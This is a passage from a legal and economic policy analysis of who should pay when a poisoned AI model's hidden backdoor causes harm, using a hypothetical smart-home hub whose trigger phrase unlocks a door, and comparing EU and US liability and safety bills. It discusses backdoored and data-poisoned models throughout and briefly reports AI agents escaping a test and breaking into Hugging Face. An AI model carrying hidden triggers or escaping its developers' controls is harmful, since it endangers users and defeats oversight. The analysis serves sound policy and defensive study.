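The same paper suggests borrowing from the US "superfund" rules on polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. That approach could make the publisher of HouseCommands, the poisoned dataset, liable. The publisher might have stopped the attack with very little effort by reviewing odd submissions, but it gives its data away and might stop publishing if it faced liability. A commercial data vendor can vet its contributors and include the risk in its price, so the case for making it pay is much stronger.

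Other proposals divide the loss. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but hosts and deployers may deserve a share if their choices contribute to the harm. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*.

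*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to placing the full burden on any one party, because that party would answer for things it did not know about or control. This is a fair point about blame, but liability can also lead a company to acquire the knowledge it lacks, for instance by demanding training records from its supplier. Dividing responsibility is also risky, because if enough companies contribute to a harm, each can shift the blame to another. Hopkins and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands."

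### A billion-dollar backdoor

An invented example shows how the choice affects prevention. Suppose 500 integrators build products on the same model. There is a 1% chance that a backdoor in it will cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected loss is

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

The developer can screen the model for $2 million, which halves the risk and so saves $5 million on average. If the integrators did the screening instead, at $50,000 each, they would spend $25 million in total for the same result. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for this precaution, but it has a financial reason to screen only if it expects to pay for enough of the harm.

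| Who bears the loss | What that party saves by screening | What screening costs it | Does it screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in full | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Developer, 20% of it | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| Developer with only $30 million in assets | $150,000 | $2 million | No |
| 500 integrators, in equal shares | $10,000 each | $50,000 each | No |

The developer in the third row can lose at most $30 million, so halving a 1% risk of losing that much saves only 0.005 × $30 million = $150,000.

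If the integrators could bargain easily, they would pay the developer to screen even if the law placed the whole loss on them, because each would gain $10,000 from a screened model and its share of the screening bill would be only $4,000. But an integrator may be unable to verify that the developer did the work, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

Which party is the cheapest cost avoider also depends on the precaution. Suppose each integrator can add a second check before dangerous actions for $2,000, and this also halves the risk. The checks cost $1 million in total and are worthwhile even if the developer screens, because they save another $2.5 million. If the developer bore the whole loss, the integrators would have no financial reason to add them. If the two sides split the loss equally and the integrators added their checks, screening would save the developer only $1.25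 million, so the developer would not screen.

A better rule would make the seller of the finished product pay the victim in full, then let the seller recover the money from any company that omitted a worthwhile precaution. The victim would not have to work out which company was to blame. A developer that skipped the screening would face an expected bill of $5 million, even if the integrators had added their checks.

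### When a court cannot see the precautions

Under this rule, companies are strictly liable to the victim, but liability between the companies depends on fault. The standards differ because a victim may struggle to prove what happened inside a developer, whereas companies can keep records of each other's work.

Suppose victims had to prove negligence, and when a developer had skipped the screening, they could prove it only one time in ten. A developer that skipped it would then expect to pay 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million, which is less than the $2 million screening would cost. Under strict liability, a court would not need to know whether the developer had screened, and a solvent developer would screen to save $5 million. A negligence rule would give the developer enough reason to screen only if victims could prove the omission more than one time in five.

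According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo goes further, arguing that courts lack the information to judge what was foreseeable or what a precaution was worth to society, and that under strict liability they don't have to. But he considers the cheapest cost avoider just as hard to identify. Legislators can partly avoid that difficulty by choosing the responsible party once for a whole class of products, though they may choose badly.

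*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed defence of negligence. Its main objection to general strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model causes, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so the developer may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Negligence lets a court take those wider benefits into account.

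To help victims prove carelessness, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it when a model malfunctions badly, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. He reasons that such a malfunction strongly suggests the developer either skipped a check or knew about the danger. This works well for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but less well for a hidden backdoor, which can get past even a careful developer. If juries inferred carelessness from every triggered backdoor, developers would in effect be strictly liable for them.

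Negligence cases can also reveal how a company behaves. An article in Lawfare favours them because they examine the people who build AI, whereas product liability focuses on the product. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this advantage but doubts it is fair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

### If screening finds nothing

Now suppose the attacker has tested the backdoor against every known scanner, so screening does not reduce the risk. Spending $2 million on screening would then be a waste under any liability rule. The expected loss is still $10 million, and the choice of who bears it still affects three things.

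A liable developer would need to charge each of the 500 integrators about $20,000 more to cover the risk. A rival that used better-protected data could charge less, which would give buyers a reason to prefer its model even if they knew nothing about poisoning.

Liability would also give the developer a reason to take precautions that do not depend on finding the backdoor, such as refusing data from anonymous contributors, using a fixed version of each dataset, and limiting which employees can alter the training code.

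Finally, liability affects how widely companies use models. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell explains that an injurer who must pay for every accident considers how much to engage in an activity as well as how carefully. A strictly liable integrator might leave the lock out of its hub if customers valued voice control of the lock at less than the expected cost of burglaries. Under negligence, it could ignore the risk that remained after reasonable care.

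Weil makes a related argument for strict liability. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence has "no purchase" on dangers that science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case in which a judge said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". That reply is convincing for a hub that controls a lock, but Weil has the better argument about hidden dangers in a general-purpose model, since any model trained on web text might be poisoned and a jury is unlikely to call every release careless.

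Some people fear that liability will reduce the use of AI too much. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers all had liability waivers, and that software has largely escaped liability. These examples show that technology can flourish without full liability, but they don't show that full liability would have made it fail. Victims can still be compensated under a waiver. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a US vaccine injury fund that makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

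Liability is a poor way to pay for better scanners, and public funding is a more direct one. The Institute for Law & AI explains in a post that safety research is a public good, so a company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. If one developer invents a scanner that finds hidden backdoors and publishes the method, its competitors can use it too.

### Whether to exempt open-source developers

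Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover its liability, and it usually cannot control what people build with the model. Most of the benefit goes to strangers, including researchers who study the weights for security flaws. An integrator that earns money from a free model can test it, limit what the model controls and buy insurance, so it seems fair to make the integrator pay.

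The worked example supports the argument against an exemption. If the law exempts the developer and each integrator bears only its own share of the loss, nobody has enough reason to screen. The developer also cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that liability rules should cover both commercial and non-commercial open-source systems. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

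Ramakrishnan also points out that victims may find it harder to prove an attacker used a particular model if its weights are public, because the developer has no usage records. Liability can therefore encourage developers to release weights publicly, which is the riskier option, and an exemption for open models would strengthen that incentive.

An exemption makes the most sense for people who publish a model without a commercial purpose and disclose their training data and code. Outsiders can then check them for poisoning, and integrators could each pay a foundation or hosting platform $4,000 to screen the model once for all of them. The case for an exemption is much weaker for a company that releases only weights to attract customers to its paid services, because it can use that income to cover the risk. Neither kind of developer should escape liability for ignoring a credible warning that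 its data was poisoned.

Kahn also suggests that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to build the finished products itself. Letting developers recover money from integrators that omitted obvious safeguards would reduce this pressure.

### Companies that are victims themselves

Making a developer pay compensation does not punish it, though it can look like punishment for someone else's crime when the developer is itself the victim of an attacker who poisoned its data. If the police cannot find the criminals, the loss must fall on somebody innocent. The resident did not choose the model and had no control over its training, while the companies earned money from it and can spread the cost over many customers.

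The law already expects some companies to guard against other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision that anyone who holds anthrax must take care to stop a thief from using it to kill. That decision imposed a duty of care rather than strict liability. Anthrax and Weil's tiger are also limited comparisons, because their owners know they are dangerous, whereas an honest developer believes its model is sound.

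The objection is stronger against fines and punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Courts should reserve these for companies that were at fault, such as those that knew about a backdoor and kept selling the product.

### Companies too small to pay

A developer with $30 million in assets will not screen under strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such companies better incentives, because taking care can free them from liability altogether. In the example, negligence doubles the developer's gain from screening to $300,000, still far below the $2 million cost. Screening would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $200 million in assets under negligence, or more than $400 million under strict liability.

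Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion in harm. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Cost to the developer under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
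| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer saves the most money by choosing the basic one. Negligence improves matters if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. If courts demand the comprehensive programme, the developer will still choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million instead of $200 million. On these numbers, negligence can lead the developer to adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan thinks it gives a significant incentive to adopt either.

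Weil would use punitive damages to make developers take account of harms larger than their assets. Courts would have to award these damages after a smaller incident, while the company could still pay. This would be hard to reconcile with the principle that an honest victim of poisoning should not be punished. Compulsory insurance would avoid this problem if insurers were willing to sell it. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators must also require precautions in advance, because a company already facing ruin may take even greater risks to save itself.

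### The incentive not to look

A hub maker that scans a model it has already sold and finds a backdoor has to pay for repairs, alarm its customers and create a document that a claimant's lawyer can use. If it doesn't scan, it may be able to say after a burglary that it knew nothing. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive not to look one of the most serious faults of liability as a way to govern AI, because society depends on developers to investigate their own models.

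Strict liability partly solves the problem. The hub maker must compensate the victim whether or not it knew about the backdoor, so it has a reason to find the backdoor before a burglar uses it. But evidence that it knew can still expose it to punitive damages. Strict liability can also make evidence of what caused the harm more damaging to the maker. It might stop recording the commands its hubs receive, for instance, because a recording could prove that a trigger phrase had opened the door.

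One remedy is to make developers pay more if they fail to look for a compromise. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that harm someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, and similar penalties for those that did not hire independent investigators. But these penalties would apply only after someone has suffered harm and won a lawsuit, which may never happen with a dormant backdoor.

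A safe harbour, which protects a company from certain penalties if it meets set conditions, could work earlier. To reward investigation without shifting the loss to victims, it could:

- protect a company from fines and punitive damages, but not from claims for compensation
- require a report within days of confirming the backdoor, with the affected model versions and datasets
- require prompt repairs and warnings to customers
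- stop claimants from using the report itself as proof of carelessness, while leaving them free to use the underlying facts

A company might file a vague report to gain protection, or delay confirming a suspicion to postpone the deadline. The safe harbour should therefore exclude companies that hid evidence or delayed an investigation after a credible warning. The safe harbour would do little for a company that mainly fears losing customers, because it cannot protect the company's reputation.

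### What insurance can add

Insurance can pay victims when a small company cannot, and it replaces a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium. Insurers can also improve safety. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, gives the example of the National Fire Protection Association, founded by fire insurers in 1896, whose model codes have shaped American building rules. An AI insurer could likewise charge a lower premium to a hub maker that scanned its models and required a PIN. Weil and Arnold (2025) stress that this will probably not work without liability, since a company that never has to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

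Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that insurers will have this effect. The US government had similar hopes for cyber insurance in 2012, but most insurers still set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. They rely on questionnaires that may record whether a company uses a safeguard but not whether it works. Some may also avoid collecting detailed incident data because claimants could obtain it and use it against the insured companies. By contrast, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law has pushed companies towards better computer security. Both views could be right if the threat of lawsuits improves security but insurance weakens the effect.

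Checking a model for backdoors is harder than checking whether a company uses strong passwords, so Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts apply strongly here. Some specialist insurers are trying to solve the problem with independent testing. A post by the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for one of these insurers, leaves open whether such testing will spread good practice or become a formality.

Wider liability can also make customers pay for insurance twice. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance. If companies insure against the same injuries, they may add the premium to their prices. This is a good argument against strict liability where it brings no safety benefit. It is weaker where the victim's insurer can recover its money from the company responsible, and it doesn't apply to losses that the victim's own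 insurance doesn't cover.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Many older business policies do not mention AI and may therefore cover losses from it. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for policies covering directors' liability, professional errors and the management of other people's assets. It applies to a customer's use or development of AI, and to a failure to identify AI content from someone else.

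In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies.

| Form | What it excludes, if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

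The last form matters most to a hub maker because it could remove cover for the resident's injuries. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from a trade association of insurance agents, reports that the forms define generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A voice assistant built on a language model probably meets that definition. The maker could argue that the injury arose from a burglary and an unlocked door, but insurers will reply that the model unlocked the door. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the exclusions filed this year do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it buys. An integrator may therefore lose cover even if another company trained the model.

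CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers are not necessarily using the approved exclusions. In July, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expected rapid adoption but did not yet know how many insurers would apply them or how broadly. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses, such as those from business interruption. A hub maker should therefore check all its policies at renewal, not just its general liability cover.

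### One model, thousands of claims

An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents independently. Suppose one insurer covers all 500 integrators, each with a 1% chance of a $2 million loss. If they use 500 unrelated models, the insurer expects five claims, or $10 million. With $30 million it could pay 15 claims, and the chance of more than 15 is below one in 10,000.

If the customers all use the same model, the expected loss is still $10 million. But there is now a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 500 claims at once, totaling $1 billion. Adding more customers that use the model makes the possible loss larger without making it more predictable. Covering different industries or countries does not help either, because the same weights may run in a hospital in Ohio and a warehouse in Spain.

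A backdoor can be worse for an insurer than an ordinary fault, because an attacker may be able to trigger many copies at once. The insurer may not know which customers share a model, since many published models lack reliable records of which models they were built from.

Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer, according to CSIS, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of the harm in the example. CSIS therefore suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop, under which the government would cover catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can absorb. A backstop would protect victims and insurers, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent the largest losses unless the government made precautions such as screening a condition of cover.

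## Which changes to the law are being proposed?

Of the main proposals before legislators in December 2026, only the AI LEAD Act, an American bill, would probably have improved the injured resident's position in the home-security case. Most of the others cover only the largest AI models or punish only recklessness. The European Union has no formal proposal, because the European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive in 2025. The American bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

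### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the new Product Liability Directive. The product liability proposal required no proof of carelessness. The AI proposal kept each country's negligence law but made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

It did this in two ways. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and if the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. The directive also helped with causation. Someone harmed by an AI system normally has to prove two links:

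carelessness → the system's output → the harm.

The first link is the hard one to prove because it depends on what happened inside the model. The directive would have let a court presume that link if the victim proved three things: the company had broken a rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output caused the harm.

Suppose the integrator had a legal duty to scan the downloaded model and did not. The resident would have to prove that the integrator skipped the scan and that the hub opened the door. The court could then presume that skipping the scan caused the hub to open the door. The integrator could rebut this with evidence that a scan would have missed the backdoor.

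The withdrawn directive would have helped the resident little. The hub may not be a high-risk system. If it is not, the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the court could have presumed causation only if it found causation excessively difficult to prove. An integrator that took reasonable care would have owed nothing. The Product Liability Directive already gives the resident a better claim for the injury. The withdrawn directive would have been more useful for losses that product liability does not cover, such as the home business's erased records, if national negligence law compensates for them.

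### The debate over a replacement

The Commission withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued about the withdrawal in the European Parliament.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it have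 not yet taken effect.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the centre-right is not united. Axel Voss, a German conservative, led the Parliament's work on the directive before its withdrawal, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Voss is among the members who see gaps in the law.

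For a product like the hub, van Sparrentak's comparison matches the law about to take effect, because the new Product Liability Directive treats software much like a charger. Kokalari's reply has a larger weakness, which is that the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not make anyone compensate an injured person.

The best argument for a new act is that product liability does not cover some victims. Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, and only over products that a company has placed on the market. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company and the agents were still in testing. Uuk argues that European businesses lack full protection against such experiments. A poisoned model could cause the same kind of harm if a test happened to contain the trigger.

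A new act would also need a standard of liability. The charger comparison implies strict liability, whereas the withdrawn directive required fault. In 2020 the Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million on compensation for death or injury. Under such a rule, a business could receive compensation even if nobody had been careless. The rule might not cover the home-security hub, depending on how legislators defined high risk.

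A replacement is unlikely soon because only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this kind, and Virkkunen has said the existing rules are enough.

### American bills on who pays

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. People suing over an unreasonably dangerous defect would not have to prove carelessness.

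The bill has no size threshold, so it could apply to Household-4B, the small model in the hub. Its developer could no longer argue, as it can under state law, that weights are not a product. The bill would also help residents of the five states that do not recognise strict product liability. An integrator that substantially modifies a system would be liable as if it were the developer. Developers of open-weight models would get no special exemption, and the usual objection to holding developers strictly liable for models they give away applies here too.

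A year later Hawley proposed a narrower bill aimed at AI agents that hack other people's systems. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming. Later that day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

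Several senators from both parties had argued for this kind of liability at a hearing on 30 September, saying it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

The word "reckless" limits what the bill could do about hidden backdoors. In American law it usually means ignoring a known serious risk, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A developer that never suspected its data was poisoned would not be liable under the bill, but one that trained on HouseCommands, the poisoned dataset, despite a credible warning might be. The resident would have a better chance with a state negligence claim, as long as the bill did not block such claims.

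Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI because they often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He thinks state tort law is flexible enough to cover many cases, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This could help people who never agreed to a developer's terms of service, such as a guest injured by the intruder.

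None of these liability proposals would do much about a dormant backdoor, since each is meant to compensate for harm or punish it.

### American bills on testing and reporting

Three other bills would regulate the most advanced models before they cause harm. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

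The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It set duties according to a developer's size, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises:

- A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
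- If it also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, it must register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
- A third tier covers the very largest developers.

Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The July version could have affected some integrators. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the threshold counts the original training run plus any later "substantial modification". Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²² to modify it. The total is

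2 × 10²⁶ + 10²² > 10²⁶.

If the modification is substantial, the start-up may have become a frontier developer, although it supplied only about 0.005% of the computing. It would then have to report incidents, but it would not need an audit until it reached the higher tier. The rule makes some sense for backdoors, because an attacker can add one during fine-tuning. But it would be a heavy burden for a start-up that had only taught a model the names of the company's products, so the definition of "substantial" would matter a great deal.

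Whether a developer must report a dormant backdoor depends on how a law defines an incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definition in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm, unlike most of the categories in the state laws. Such wording could cover a backdoor that a developer finds before it causes harm. The draft also left out the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers.

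Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than FRONTIER by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models.

The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Evaluators working inside a company could get access to a model's weights and training data, which the best backdoor scanners require. But the law would have to require evaluators to look for backdoors, because ordinary safety tests tend to miss them.

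The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues credit with a liability regime. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This probably covers a triggered backdoor. The developer of a poisoned model could argue that the attacker intended the action, but it would be odd for a rule about developers to depend on an attacker's intentions. The rule also appears to apply however careful the developer was.

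Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If a new Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

All three bills cover only frontier models, and Household-4B is tens of thousands of times too small to be one. The bills would help a hub that relied on a frontier model, because one check at the developer would protect every product built on that model. Small models need a different test, based on what the model controls. The Cyber Resilience Act already takes this approach by listing smart locks as important products regardless of the software inside.

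### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

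Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

A backdoor that let an attacker shut down hospitals could usually meet these conditions only once an attack was close, because nobody knows when, or whether, someone will use a dormant backdoor. An evaluator could therefore find a dangerous backdoor and have no duty under this provision to report it. Removing the word "imminent" for deliberate compromises would fix this.

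The draft would also override some state AI laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies", but after the criticism the company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

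*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that an earlier draft by Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. The effect on victims would depend on the override's scope. If it covers only laws written for AI, the resident can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. If it also blocks those claims, the resident could end up with less protection than before.

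### The case for relying on existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that President Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding".

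In the home-security case, Bessent and Sacks are largely right. The resident already has good claims against the integrator in most states. Courts can apply old principles to new products without waiting for Congress, and state attorneys general are using consumer protection law against AI companies.

Their position is weaker where the law is unsettled. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unclear whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Lawsuits could take years to resolve this, and companies may settle the cases that would clarify the most, as the parties did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Liability law also rarely requires a company to warn anyone about a dormant backdoor, so relying on it alone would leave most disclosure gaps open.

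The administration, too, is using measures besides liability. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A test based on what a model can do is better targeted than one based on computing power, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing. But it would not cover the hub, which needs no hacking skill to use a backdoor it already controls.

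### Smaller changes to the supply chain

Some narrower ideas would do more about hidden backdoors, though they have had less attention in Congress.

Friedman and Leiserson suggest a duty to keep full records of a model's origin and to answer questions about them. That duty would have made it quicker to find the other affected hubs, but it would not have prevented the burglary.

Records of what a system did are just as useful. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make the largest developers preserve forensic records of incidents, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. If a similar rule had applied to makers of security products, a recording of the trigger phrase might have survived when the assistant wiped the hub. Recordings of people's homes raise privacy problems, so the rule would need a short retention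 period.

A shared register could warn companies that current law doesn't require anyone to notify. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed a public database of AI security and safety incidents in their Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Reporting would have been voluntary and could have covered near misses, a category that fits a dormant backdoor well. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

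Such a register could have prevented the burglary if somebody had noticed the doctored voice commands before the integrator sold the hub. Otherwise it would have helped only afterwards, by alerting other manufacturers that used Household-4B. Its operator would have to verify reports, since a rival could try to get an uncompromised model listed. The operator should also withhold the names of vulnerable products until customers have an update.

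The same bill would have made federal agencies adapt two catalogues of software flaws to AI. One is the CVE programme, which gives each flaw a number so that companies can check it against their lists of components. The programme can also number deliberate backdoors, and in March 2024 it assigned CVE-2024-3094 to one that an attacker had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux. An entry for Household-4B would be harder to write, because it should also cover fine-tuned and merged versions whose files have different hashes.

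In the EU, an identifier could have a direct legal effect from December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities starts to apply. If Household-4B had an entry by then, the integrator could not lawfully put a new hub on the market with the backdoor still in it. Issuing identifiers seems the most useful of the small changes, because it would bring a backdoor found by one person under a duty that will bind every manufacturer anyway.

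Someone has to discover a compromise before anyone can disclose it. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. A 2025 proposal led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, added a centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. Anyone can already study a public dataset or published weights, so legal protection would matter most for the fine-tuned model inside the hub, where a researcher who extracted it might fear a lawsuit from the integrator. The reporting centre could also have told the developer of Household-4B, whom the integrator does not have to inform until December 2027.

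Mandatory independent checks have the most political support. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others signed a letter asking Senate leaders to require independent audits of advanced models. An earlier bill by Hawley, cosponsored by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises the programme as standardised and classified testing for the likelihood of incidents such as a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon.

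An independent tester of the hub could have found the backdoor, but only with the weights and a suitable scanner. The tester could more easily have recommended a PIN requirement, and could have seen the need for one without knowing anything about the training data.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would be liable or bound | Trigger | Who is told | Dormant backdoor? | Open-weight models and integrators |
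|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Companies at fault under national law | Harm from an AI system's output | Victims, if a court orders disclosure | No | No exemption for open weights; integrators liable for their own fault |
| New EU liability act (idea only) | AI companies | Harm, perhaps including harm during testing | Undecided | Unlikely | Undecided |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Harm from a defective system | Nobody | No | No exemption for open weights; covers integrators that substantially modify a model |
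| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers and users | Reckless design or deployment | No reporting duty announced | No | Could cover an integrator that acted recklessly |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm to third parties | No reporting duty announced | No | Aimed at developers |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Training such a model; an incident | Federal regulator | Depends on the definition of an incident | Could cover integrators that substantially modify a frontier model |
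| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Release of a model | Federal regulator | Only if testers find it | Small models fall outside |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Deployment; an unintended action against a third party | Federal regulator | Only if evaluators find it | Small models fall outside |
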